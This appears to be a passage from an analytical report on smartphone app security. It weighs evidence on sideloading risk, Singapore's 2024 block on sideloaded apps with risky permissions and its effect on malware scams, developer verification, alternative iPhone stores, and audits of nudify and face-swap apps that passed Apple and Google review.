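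All of these organisations have a commercial interest in the answer. Google runs the store that comes out better in its comparisons, and it used the ratios of 50 and 90 to argue for new controls on apps from elsewhere. In its 2018 review, which celebrated ten years of Android, it highlighted a ratio of 8, although a ratio of 23 could also be calculated from the same document. A company promoting the safety of Android as a whole would prefer the smaller ratio. An antivirus company has more reason to find that phones need protection wherever their apps come from.

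Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* also cites a large ratio, "15–47x more infections", as part of its case against being required to allow sideloading on iPhones. The ratio compares Android phones with iPhones, so it combines the effect of sideloading with every other difference between the two systems, including how they isolate apps and how quickly people receive security updates.

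The seriousness of the harm may matter more than any of these choices. In the 2019 data, about 30,000 devices had banking trojans, which steal money or login details, compared with 2.2 million that had any unwanted app. Banking trojans therefore barely affect the 23% figure, although one can harm its victim far more than a year of intrusive adverts.

Sideloading seems to be much more important for malware linked to financial fraud. Internal research by Google found that internet-sideloading accounted for more than 95% of installs from major families of this malware that exploit sensitive permissions, such as access to text messages. Closing that route could in principle prevent nearly all of these installs, at least until criminals found another. Google Play restricts which apps may ask for some of these permissions, so criminals who need them have a strong reason to distribute their malware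 elsewhere.

*If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (Android Authority, 2026) argues that Google should worry first about malware in its own store. Critics who say this have a good case if the aim is to reduce unwanted apps of all kinds, since most of those came from Google Play in 2019. The 95% figure is the best reply to them, and it makes Google's argument stronger on bank fraud, but outsiders can't check the data behind it.

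### Measurements since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2019 comparison on real phones with newer data. The natural replacement would be Google's *Transparency Report*, which charts the share of devices with harmful apps. But a third-party copy of the data, *Android Ecosystem Security*, covers only 2017 to 2024, so the series can't explain the jump from 50 to 90.

The newer independent studies are narrower. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compares parental-control apps from Google Play with sideloaded ones, examining their permissions, trackers, encryption and resemblance to stalkerware. Comparing apps with the same purpose removes one source of bias, because a store full of games would differ from a website full of spyware whatever rules the store had. But this approach covers only the apps available in one small category, and can't measure how often people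 install harmful ones.

Even less is known about iPhones. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of third-party iPhone app stores in Iran, notes that researchers have studied Apple's system less than Android. Android's record may be a poor guide to iPhones, because Apple controlled distribution so tightly for so long that the people who got around its restrictions were probably unusual.

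Security companies publish figures more often, but these usually measure exposure. Nearly a quarter of the devices that businesses manage have sideloaded apps, according to data from the mobile security company Zimperium in Help Net Security's *Mobile security is a frontline risk*. A device counts if it has even one sideloaded app, so sideloading could still be a tiny share of installs. The figure also does not measure how many of the apps did any harm.

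### Who sideloads, and what scanners miss

Some people sideload because they want apps that security tools flag. Google judged that eight of the ten most common harmful apps in the United States in 2018 were either wanted by users or did not significantly affect them. Four of these were tools for taking full control of a phone or bypassing its security settings. In Brazil, four of the top ten harmful apps disabled security settings so that people could use pirated apps.

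Other owners got malware from outside Play without choosing to install apps from elsewhere. Google traced much of the malware outside its store to Chamois, which came preinstalled on phones whose makers had not scanned them carefully. Chamois then downloaded more harmful apps in the background. These installs raise the malware rate outside Play.

The browser results in the 2019 study suggest how large such differences between users can be. Of the files people installed through Opera Mini, 10.5% were unwanted, compared with 3.6% for the full Opera browser. Kotzias and colleagues had no good explanation for the gap and knew of no security difference that would account for it. Browsers don't review apps as stores do, so the most likely cause is that the two browsers have different users, perhaps in different countries. If so, differences between users can produce a threefold gap without any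 difference in curation. The gap between Play and other sources was similar in size, with the average install from outside Play 3.3 times as risky as one from Play, although that figure counts installs and the browser figures count files.

A store's gatekeeping also influences where criminals distribute their apps. After Google Play first cracked down on stalkerware over a decade ago, stalkerware makers moved to their own websites and to stores that would accept them, according to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024). Such moves make the official store compare better with other sources even if nobody is safer. Suppose Play delivers 1,000 harmful installs in a million and other sources deliver 1,000 in 100,000, a rate ten times as high. If a crackdown moves 500 of Play's harmful installs to the other sources, their rate rises to about 30 times Play's, but the total remains 2,000.

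None of these figures include undetected malware, and Google's are especially likely to undercount it. Google removes an app from Play once it knows the app is harmful, so the harmful apps still in the store at any moment are mostly those its scanner has missed. They enter the statistics only if Google catches them later. In some tests, the scanner caught only about two-thirds of malware in real time, while specialised security apps caught nearly all of it, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From the War on Malicious Mobile Apps*.

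Missed malware distorts the ratio if the scanner misses a larger share in one channel than in the other. Malware in Play has already passed Google's checks, so Google may well detect a smaller share of it. Suppose Google detects a third of the harmful installs from Play and two-thirds of those from elsewhere. The true rates behind the 2018 figures would then be 0.12% and 1.38%, and the ratio would be 11.5 instead of 23.

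## What happened when sideloading was restricted or opened up

Singapore has the best-documented case of a limit on sideloading. In February 2024, Google began blocking certain sideloaded apps on Android phones there, and police reports of malware-enabled scams fell from 1,899 in 2023 to 289 in 2024. This comparison follows one population through a rule change, which avoids a weakness of comparing app stores with other sources. But other things changed in Singapore too, and about three-quarters of the fall from the peak came before the block began.

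### How the Singapore block works

The scams usually started with an ordinary purchase. In 2023, criminals disguised malware as apps for buying food or booking home cleaning or pet grooming, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$385.6mil in first half of 2024* (2024). Once installed, such malware can read the one-time passwords that banks send and help thieves empty the victim's account.

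Singapore police received about 2,000 reports of phone malware between January 2022 and November 2023 (Shanmugam (2024), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Number of Internet Banking Scams*). Most of them must date from 2023, so the crime was fairly new. All the cases involved Android phones. One likely reason is that iPhone owners in Singapore could not install apps from websites. Criminals may also have written malware only for Android because it was the easier target.

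Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) announced the block on 7 February 2024 as a pilot with Google, to reach phones gradually from the following weeks. When someone tries to install an app from a browser, a messaging app or a file manager, Play Protect checks which permissions the app declares. It stops the installation if the app asks for any of these four:

- reading text messages
- receiving text messages
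- reading notifications
- using the accessibility service, which helps disabled people operate a phone but also lets an app see what is on the screen.

Google's research had found that nearly all installs of the major fraud malware using such permissions came through these routes.

Unlike a malware scan, the block doesn't require evidence that a particular app is harmful, so it can stop previously unknown malware, but it also stops legitimate apps that need the same permissions. It does not apply to other app stores or to fraudulent apps that don't need the four permissions.

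### The fall began before the block

Police figures for half-years and quarters show when the fall happened.

| Period | Malware-enabled scams | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 687 | 115 |
| July–September 2023 | About 930 | 310 |
| October–December 2023 | About 280 | 93 |
| January–June 2024 | 95 | 16 |
| July–December 2024 | 194 | 32 |

The quarterly figures come from a speech to parliament by a minister of state for home affairs (Sun (2024), in *Committee of Supply Debate 2024 on "Advancing the Fight against Scams"*). She said cases fell 70% in the last quarter of 2023, to about 280, which implies about 930 in the quarter before. The two quarters add up to about 1,210, close to the 1,212 cases left after subtracting the first half of 2023 from the year's total.

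Cases peaked and then fell steeply before Google had blocked anything. The comparison that makes the block look most effective, an 86% fall in cases from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2024, leaves out both the peak and the timing of that fall.

Cases then doubled in the second half of 2024, although the block had been running for months and had presumably reached more phones. Criminals may have found ways around it, and some of the increase may have come from computers, because the police category covers malware on any device. Even after doubling, the monthly rate was only about a third of what it had been just before the block.

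Later figures are less complete. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports a significant fall in malware losses, but a single very large case had inflated the 2024 total, so a fall was almost certain. *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* (Chen, 2026) reports that police knew of at least eight cases between 1 April and 18 June 2026 in which criminals used Android malware against older people, who lost at least S$69,000. These cases all belong to one variant of the scam, in which victims saw social media adverts for senior citizens' activities, so the figures are a minimum for Android malware scams in that period.

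### How much credit the block deserves

The block's effect depends on how many scams there would have been without it. If cases had stayed at their late 2023 level, there would have been about 560 in the first half of 2024. The actual number was 95, which is 83% lower. If cases had instead kept falling by 70% a quarter, there would have been about 109 (84 in the first quarter and 25 in the second), and the actual number is only 13% lower than that.

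Neither assumption is very plausible. A fall of 70% every quarter would have almost eliminated the crime by the end of 2024, when it was growing again. Assuming a flat level leaves out the effect of other defences that were spreading. The flat level implies 1,120 cases in 2024 against the actual 289, but that 74% reduction would be the combined effect of everything that changed.

Sun attributed the fall in late 2023 to security features in banking apps and to face verification for high-risk withdrawals from the state pension fund. In an announcement published by Finextra as *Singapore banks step up security against scams*, the banks' association said its members' new anti-malware tools had protected customers from at least S$18.6 million in potential losses. In November 2023, banks introduced Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that can't be transferred online. By the end of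 2024, more than 245,000 customers had used it to lock nearly S$20.9 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*.

The banks also stopped using one-time passwords, in phases, for account logins by customers who had a digital token on their phone. This made stolen text messages less useful. Telecoms companies meanwhile let subscribers block calls and texts from abroad, which removed one way of reaching victims.

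Police have not tried to separate these effects. In their 2024 brief, they credit several measures by the government, banks and telecoms companies. An assistant commissioner quoted by The Star credited the anti-malware measures in banking apps and the Android protection.

Some of the banks' measures also restricted sideloading. In August 2023, OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, began locking customers out of its app when it detected sideloaded apps with risky permissions on their phones. Part of the fall before February 2024 may therefore be evidence for restricting sideloaded apps, though not for Google's way of doing it. A bank's check protects the account that criminals want to reach while leaving people free to install what they like.

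Some decline was also likely without government action. The crime had grown quickly to a peak in the third quarter of 2023, and governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst. Waves of fraud often subside as the public learns to recognise the trick.

The block probably helped, perhaps a good deal, since cases fell by far more than half between late 2023 and early 2024. But the police figures are compatible with almost any effect from small to large. Google introduced the block gradually, so it could narrow this range by comparing fraud on phones that had the block with fraud on similar phones that did not yet have it. Bank measures and public awareness affected both groups, so the comparison would remove most of their influence. Neither Google nor the agency appears to have published such a comparison.

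### Whether the scammers went elsewhere

Singapore's 2024 figures are only weak evidence that criminals switched from malware to other kinds of scam. Total scams rose by 10.6%, from 46,563 to 51,501, while malware-enabled scams fell by 1,610. That fall was about a third of the size of the overall increase of 4,938, so even if every missing malware scam had been replaced by another kind, displacement would not explain most of the increase.

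One case accounts for the rise in malware losses from about S$34 million in 2023 to S$129.1 million in 2024, even though the number of cases fell by 85%. The victim lost about S$125 million after he clicked on links to a fake job interview and ran a script on his laptop that targeted cryptocurrency wallets. Without that case, malware losses fell by about 88%, to roughly S$4 million. A block on Android apps could not have prevented this theft. It also doesn't appear to be displacement, since there is no sign that the thieves had previously made fake food-ordering apps for phones, and the two crimes call for different victims and tools.

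Displaced criminals are more likely to have moved to phishing, because it also aims to get into accounts or use cards without the owner's knowledge. Phishing cases rose by 2,614 in 2024, more than the fall in malware scams. But leaving out the largest case of each type, phishing losses rose by about S$11 million, while malware losses fell by about S$30 million. Even if displaced malware gangs caused the entire rise in phishing losses, it would offset less than 40% of the fall in malware losses.

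The timing does not fit displacement very well either. Malware cases fell most steeply in late 2023 and early 2024. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) gives 3,407 phishing cases for the first half of 2024, up from an average of 2,969 per half-year in 2023. The larger increase came in the second half of 2024, when phishing cases reached 5,145 and malware scams were also rising again.

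This evidence doesn't rule out that scammers moved to other crimes or other countries. Most of them worked from abroad, and a gang that gave up on Singapore could send the same malware to phone owners elsewhere without appearing in Singapore's statistics. Police there also describe criminals adapting to other restrictions. According to Sun, scammers moved to social media and messaging apps after Singapore began blocking scam calls and texts, and more of them used local SIM cards after it blocked calls from abroad.

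Some scammers now use the official stores as well. In 2025, police noticed criminals asking victims to download fake investment apps that showed invented profits, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that this continued. These apps work without reading anyone's text messages, because the victim sends the money willingly. The scammers behind them may be investment fraudsters who never used malware, so the apps are weak evidence that the block displaced anyone. But they do show that limiting sideloading can do little against this kind of fraud.

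Most fraud in Singapore is closer to this kind than to malware, since victims made the transfer themselves in 82% of the scams reported in 2024. Malware-enabled scams accounted for only about 4% of cases and 5% of losses in 2023. If the aim is to reduce all scam losses, *c* in the formula for net reduction is therefore about 0.05, so even a perfect block with no displacement would have reduced those losses by only about 5%. The total fell by 27.6% in 2025 and by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but the number of cases fell by far too much for malware to explain the decline.

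### What a blocked attempt is worth

Google reported early on that the Singapore pilot had blocked roughly 900,000 installation attempts on 200,000 devices. By December 2024, the total had reached 1.6 million attempts on 370,000 devices, involving 25,000 apps. The company has since extended the block to 185 markets and reports that it stopped 266 million attempts in 2025.

Police statistics allow a rough estimate of how many scams those blocks could have prevented in Singapore. If malware scams had returned to their peak rate of 310 a month without the block and stayed there, there would have been about 3,100 reported cases in the roughly ten months that the block operated in 2024. If the block prevented all of them, it prevented one scam for about every 500 blocked attempts, or every 120 devices.

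Victims don't report every crime, so the true ratio could be better. But even if only one victim in ten went to the police, there would still be about 50 blocked attempts for each scam prevented, with every other assumption favoring the block.

There are several reasons for the gap. The average device had more than four blocked attempts, so many people must have tried repeatedly, perhaps with a scammer urging them on. Some of the apps were probably legitimate, since the block responds to permissions and download source, and the Singapore Police Force describes the apps only as potentially malicious. Others would have installed real malware but lost nothing, because their bank would have stopped the theft or they would have become suspicious first.

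If one in every 500 blocks prevented a scam, the 266 million blocks worldwide would have prevented about 530,000 scams. This is only an illustration, since the ratio depends on how attractive a country's bank customers are to thieves and how well its banks protect them. It would also change if criminals tried more often.

The count also leaves out attempts that the block deterred, so if the block were completely successful, the count would eventually be very low. Losses from phone malware recorded by banks and police are a much better measure, although they too need a comparison with places or phones that had no block.

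### Checking developers' identities

Google's newer restriction, Android developer verification, checks who made an app. Developers must give Google their legal name, address and contact details, and register their apps, even if they never use Google Play. Organisations must also provide a business identification number. Frey compared this to checking a traveller's identity at an airport, which is separate from screening their bags. A verified developer can therefore still distribute malware, at least until Google catches them.

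Singapore is one of the four countries where Google began enforcing the rule in September 2026. Phone owners can still install apps from unregistered developers, but only after changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. The restart should cut off a scammer who is on a call with the victim or controlling the screen remotely. The wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone, which helps because these scams depend on urgency. Open-source developers have objected to the rule, mainly because it makes them depend on Google's approval.

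Singapore's experience with SIM cards shows how criminals may get around identity checks. Despite stricter registration, scammers kept obtaining local SIM cards by using shell companies and paying people to register the cards. In 2025, police disrupted more than 115,800 mobile lines, twice as many as the year before, and most were linked to scams. The Singapore Police Force also reports that the government's technology agency helped shut down over 4,600 fraudulently created financial accounts that year. Malware gangs can likewise pay someone to register as a developer.

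Such a gang may not need many identities. In 2026, Singapore's cyber agency analysed two malicious Android files from a scam that impersonated a local business, and concluded that the malware was probably a ready-made kit that criminals buy and customise slightly. If Google links a kit's many versions to one registered developer, it can block them all at once, and the gang has to find another person to register. Verification achieves much less if each version comes from a different borrowed identity.

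Identity checks on sellers seem to have reduced scams on the shopping platform Shopee, but it is much less clear that they reduced scams across Singapore. In December 2022, Shopee began checking sellers in Singapore against government identity records, and it reported 71% fewer e-commerce scams in 2023 than in 2021. Some of that fall may have come before the checks began, since the comparison starts from 2021. Across all platforms, e-commerce scams rose from 9,783 in 2023 to 11,665 in 2024. Facebook, which had resisted similar checks, accounted for almost half of the 2023 total.

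No crime statistics are available yet to judge developer verification. Singapore's police published their last two annual briefs in late February, so figures for the end of 2026 should follow early in 2027. Those figures will probably be weak evidence, because the first phase applies only to apps from participating stores, whereas Singapore's malware scams mostly relied on persuading people to download a file directly. Pogorelec reports that Google will later extend verification to every source of installs, which would include these direct downloads.

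Singapore may also have too few cases left for a convincing test. At the early 2024 rate, police would expect about 48 malware scams in three months, and that number could easily rise or fall by 14 by chance. A reduction of less than about 30% would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand are much larger and would probably give clearer results if their banks and police counted phone malware separately.

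The best evaluation would compare countries or phones that receive the restriction early with those that receive it later. Researchers could compare the launch countries with similar neighbours, such as Malaysia and the Philippines, before and after each change. A simultaneous worldwide launch would rule out that comparison, but Google could create another by choosing at random which phones receive the restriction first and working with banks to compare thefts between the two groups. Google would also need to count malware from verified developers and watch for increases in phishing and fake investment apps, which criminals can use without registering with anyone.

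### Opening iPhones to other stores

The European Union, by contrast, required Apple to let iPhone owners install apps from other stores. Apple did so in March 2024 to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple later also let established developers distribute apps from their own websites. Japan's smartphone competition law brought other app stores to iPhones there in December 2025.

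Neither change made iPhones as open as Android phones. Apple still examines every app, whichever store supplies it, through a process called notarisation. Notarisation keeps the App Store's malware scans, its human check for deceptive apps and its identity requirement for developers. If Apple later finds malware in a notarised app, it can stop the app from opening on phones that already have it.

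Notarisation differs from ordinary App Store review mainly in leaving out most of Apple's rules on content and business. A rival store can therefore carry an app that Apple finds distasteful, but not one that Apple has identified as malware. The reform kept Apple's security checks but ended its control over what people may buy.

Several stores have opened under the European rules, including AltStore PAL, Aptoide and one run by Epic Games. Uptake seems modest, and one early entrant, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026. No official figure appears to exist for the share of iPhone installs that come from these stores, which makes it impossible to calculate their malware rate.

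No major malware outbreak seems to have been traced publicly to an alternative iPhone store in either place, but this is only mildly reassuring because these stores are so small. If, for example, they supplied 1% of iPhone installs and their apps were ten times as likely to be harmful as those in the App Store, harmful installs would rise by only 9%, and outsiders would probably not notice. Criminals also have little reason to target a store with few customers, so the risk could grow if these stores became popular.

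The absence of a known outbreak is some evidence against Apple's more alarming warnings about malware. But Europe and Japan have not introduced unrestricted sideloading, which Apple warned against most strongly, so we can learn little about its risks from their experience. Their experience so far suggests that users may keep much of an app store's protection when stores compete, as long as someone still checks every app for malware and can disable it later.

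Apple could provide far better evidence than is now public. The same iPhones run nearly the same software in countries with and without alternative stores, and each region's opening has a precise date. Apple could publish how many apps it rejects at notarisation, how many it disables afterwards and how many phones had installed them, alongside the same figures for the App Store. Comparing harmful installs per phone in the European Union and Japan with those elsewhere, before and after each opening, would show whether total harm had increased. Because Apple would still check apps from every store for malware, the comparison could not show what would happen if it gave up notarisation as well.

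## What app store review lets through

Apple and Google both forbid apps that undress people in photos, but in January 2026 each offered dozens of these "nudify" apps, all of which had passed review. They are the closest thing in an app store to a gated AI model, because the store decides whether to offer an AI capability and the person harmed is usually not the user. Reviewers have done badly at screening them, partly because the harm depends on what the user does with the app. But stores have also failed to enforce rules that a simple scan could check.

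### How review works

Before a developer submits an app, Google's developer website checks for common faults, such as misused permissions or a broken link to a privacy policy, so that the developer can fix them. Automated checks and human reviewers then examine the app. In 2025, Google added its latest generative AI models to help the reviewers find complicated malicious patterns. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company's software compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates, which lets human reviewers concentrate on the doubtful cases.

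Google keeps rechecking apps after it publishes them, and Apple reviews every update. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), developers are responsible for any outside code they include, such as advertising software, and those who try to trick the reviewers lose the app and their place in the developer programme.

Many apps load some of their screens from a website, which the developer can change without submitting an update for review. Reviewers will not see the change unless they open the app again and reach the screen that changed.

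Both companies publish yearly totals of what they stopped.

| In 2025 | Google Play | Apple's App Store |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before publication | Over 1.75 million apps | Over 2 million submissions, out of 9.1 million |
| Developer accounts closed | Over 80,000 | 193,000 |
| Privacy | Over 255,000 apps denied excessive access to sensitive data | Over 443,000 submissions rejected for privacy violations |

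Apple's larger totals are not evidence of stricter review, because the two companies count different things. Apple counts submissions, so an app that fails three times before it passes presumably adds three rejections. Nearly 800,000 of the 2 million rejected submissions were updates to existing apps. Many rejections probably went to honest developers who fixed a mistake and resubmitted. Those rejections may have improved the apps, but they didn't block criminals.

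Even a count of plainly hostile activity is hard to interpret. heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* reports that Apple blocked 711 million attempts to create fake customer accounts in 2024 and 1.1 billion in 2025, while the number of accounts it closed later for fraud and abuse fell from about 130 million to 40.4 million. These totals could mean that Apple got better at stopping fake accounts at the start, leaving fewer to close, which would make customers safer. They could also mean that bots tried more often while Apple got worse at finding the accounts that got through, which would leave customers worse off.

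In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and had then changed to commit financial fraud. Apple did not publish how long these apps had been available, how many people had installed them or how much money those people lost. The figure also excludes any similar apps that Apple has yet to find, so learning what reviewers miss requires testing apps that passed.

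### Loan apps that broke a simple rule

*The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) studies apps that offer small, quick loans in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Some lenders use these apps to copy a borrower's contacts and photos, then threaten to shame the borrower in front of family and friends if a payment is late. Google therefore bars loan apps from requesting eight permissions, including access to contacts, photos and precise location.

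The researchers examined 342 approved apps that they found on Google Play in July 2025, and 147 (43%) broke Google's policy. They also ran suspicious apps and identified 37 that sent out sensitive data as soon as someone opened them, before the person had registered or applied for a loan. After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed 93 apps with a combined total of over 300 million installs.

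The violation was visible in a file that comes with every Android app and has to declare the app's permissions. A program could compare that file with Google's list in seconds, and Google's block on sideloaded apps already works in much the same way. Google may have missed some of the apps because its systems did not recognise them as loan apps, and the ban applies only to loan apps.

The 43% is the share of apps with a forbidden permission. The share that lenders used for blackmail or other harassment could be much lower, since some lenders may have wanted access to photos only to check a customer's identity. But with so many installs, even a small share could have affected many borrowers.

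Malware also still gets past reviewers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions a fake Chrome browser that appeared the month before. The best independent measurement of the problem's overall scale is still from 2019, when Google Play delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installs on Android phones.

### Three rounds of tests on nudify apps

A nudify app turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. The most systematic checks on these apps come from the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group that investigates large technology companies. It published its first results in January 2026 in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*.

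The group searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. Using only the free features, its testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a nude body. They found 55 apps that could do this on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Together they had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, according to the analytics firm AppMagic.

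Those two totals cover all uses of the apps. DreamFace, for example, has more than 10 million downloads and mainly offers talking avatars and lip-sync videos, and nobody outside the company knows how many of its customers used it to undress someone. The group also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, and a few whose paid templates it could see but not test. The 705 million figure therefore measures how widely available the capability was, and the number of people who abused it was probably far smaller.

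The companies removed apps within hours or days of getting the list from an outside group, but an app could stay in the stores for more than a year before anyone complained. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28 apps, though the group counted 27, and had warned the developers of others. Google first said it had suspended several, and within hours it had removed 31. Bodiva, an iPhone app that stripped a test figure naked at the tap of a button, had launched 11 months earlier. RemakeFace, a face-swap app with 5.5 million downloads, had been out since 2024.

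The group repeated its tests twice in 2026, with different searches each time.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | A few terms, plus CNBC's list | Top 10 results for 7 terms | Top 15 results for 14 terms, using teenagers' accounts |
| Apps found | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 20 on Google Play, 18 on the App Store | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
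| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported that about 40% of the apps in each store's search results could undress women in images. Both stores also ran adverts for some of these apps. As testers typed, Apple's search box suggested phrases that led to nine nudify apps, while Google's suggestions led to two. Apple sells and places the adverts in its store, so its advertising checks failed as well as its app review. After the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

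The apps DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all produced nude images in January but refused when the group tested them again in April, although they would still show a woman in a bikini. Adding a filter to a popular app may prevent more abuse than removing the app, because customers who mostly want harmless features have no reason to look for a replacement.

Most of the increase in the October figures probably comes from the wider search. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access* (2026), testers added general phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". The apps they found averaged about 41 million downloads each, compared with 11 million in January, so the list must include mainstream editing tools. The rise from 705 million downloads to 5.5 billion therefore can't show that the problem grew eightfold, but the new total does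 suggest that a great many people already have an app that can do this, whether or not they know it.

The October testers used accounts for a 13-year-old boy and could download dozens of these apps even with parental controls on. Both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, so a developer who describes a nudify app as a harmless photo editor gets the age rating of a harmless photo editor.

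By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", which the group could still search for in April. Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company explicitly banned apps that generate intimate images without consent and tightened its rules on hidden features. But apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. Google can delete apps from people's phones and does so with the most harmful malware, so it appears to have chosen not to treat these apps as seriously.

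### Why reviewers miss these apps

Malware usually contains the code that does the harm, so reviewers can identify it by finding that code. But a face-swap app uses the same code to put a friend's face on a film poster as on a nude body, depending on what the user chooses. Users are also less likely to report this problem than malware, because someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate wants the app to allow it.

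Reviewers can check whether an app has a safeguard, even though they can't know how customers will use it. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) shows a simple way to do this. The researchers searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps, of which 155 worked and let the user supply both the face and the body. They tried four times in each app to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using men and women of lighter and darker skin because nudity filters don't work equally well on everyone.

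Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that 109 of 155 apps (70%) had no safeguard and made the images, 16 refused only some of the attempts, and 30 refused them all. The share with no safeguard was 80% on the App Store and 59% on Google Play. The researchers did not try to defeat any filter, so a determined user would probably succeed with more of the apps.

None of the apps described itself as a nudify app, so a reviewer who read only the store listing would have had little reason to reject one. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told the news site Context that Apple would have to check what an app can do instead of relying on its description. Testing each app with four uploads would add only modest work, since only a fraction of the 9.1 million submissions Apple handles each year are for apps that edit pictures of people. Daffalla and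 colleagues want stores and lawmakers to require filters in such apps. Similar tests might also help with companion apps. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* describes almost 500 of them, many of which do too little to stop customers from basing a chatbot on a real person without that person's consent.

The law makes some of this testing harder. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the United States has no exemption letting approved organisations check whether an AI system can produce sexual images of children. Britain created a defence for authorised testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation. Tests with images of adults, like those in the face-swap study, can still show whether an app blocks nudity at all.

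Many of the new laws against nudify tools also do little about general-purpose apps. In England and Wales, the offence of making a generator of child abuse images depends on the maker's intent, and Texas bans only systems whose sole purpose is to produce such material. A photo editor that merely lacks a filter would probably fall outside both laws. Minnesota instead prohibits services that let people nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service's main purpose. Mai and colleagues consider determining whether a model is specialised for abuse an unsolved technical problem. Until legislators or researchers resolve this, the stores' own rules will matter more than criminal law for most of the apps in these audits.

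*An app store also has less information about how an app is used than the company that runs the AI model behind it.* In April, the Tech Transparency Project tested an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which sent images to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The app produced a topless picture on request, although Grok's own app had refused similar requests. The developer said he had not known that Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings. Any developer who builds on a model can make the same mistake, and a store has to catch it separately in each app. The model's operator receives requests from all the apps and could block such images in all of them at once. Gating at the model has this advantage only if the model stays on the operator's servers.

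### Apps that change after approval

Some developers deceive reviewers. In November 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics described a Google Play app that offered new hairstyles and outfits to anyone who installed it directly from the store. People who came through an advert on one of Meta's platforms could instead see screens for making sexual images, which loaded from a website. The researchers used the settings of related websites to trace 444 linked app records, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store.

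Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had changed the website content afterwards. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) also reports that Apple removed 19 of the apps, but only after the magazine WIRED had supplied the web addresses. Google had removed most of the related apps before WIRED contacted it.

The stores may therefore have caught much of this network without help. But the 444 records can't give a success rate, because the apps were not all on sale at the same time and some developers may have withdrawn their own. Gangwar reports that the apps led back to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. A group that can produce hundreds of near-identical apps can easily replace any that a store removes, so it loses little from each removal.

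Four test uploads at submission would not have exposed this trick, because the reviewers would have seen only the hairstyle editor. Reviewers would have to return later and arrive through the adverts, as customers did. The adverts were not hard to find, since AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 that fitted the network's pattern in Meta's public advert library from January 2026 onwards. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the websites. This may have hurt the network more than losing 19 apps, because customers reached the hidden screens through the adverts.

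### Whether the stores' income matters

Apple and Google take up to 30% of what customers pay inside apps, and critics suspect this makes them less careful. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). In the letters, the city attorney accused them of continuing to process payments for illegal images after nearly a year of warnings (InternetUA, 2026, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*). Apple responded that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

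The app stores' direct income from nudify apps seems too small to explain why they allow them. A 30% share of the $117 million in the January audit would be about $35 million, spread over several years and two of the world's richest companies. The October figure suggests that the stores have a stronger financial reason to hesitate before banning bestselling photo editors. If they removed every popular editor that lacked a filter, they would risk losing their share of $3.9 billion, most of which probably came from people making harmless pictures.

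This would fit how Apple has handled such cases, removing some apps and giving other developers time to fix theirs. A June 2026 rule change made that approach more formal. Apple can now remove apps whose developers have no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). But giving developers time is also a reasonable response to an honest mistake, so the companies' behaviour isn't enough to determine how much the money influences them.

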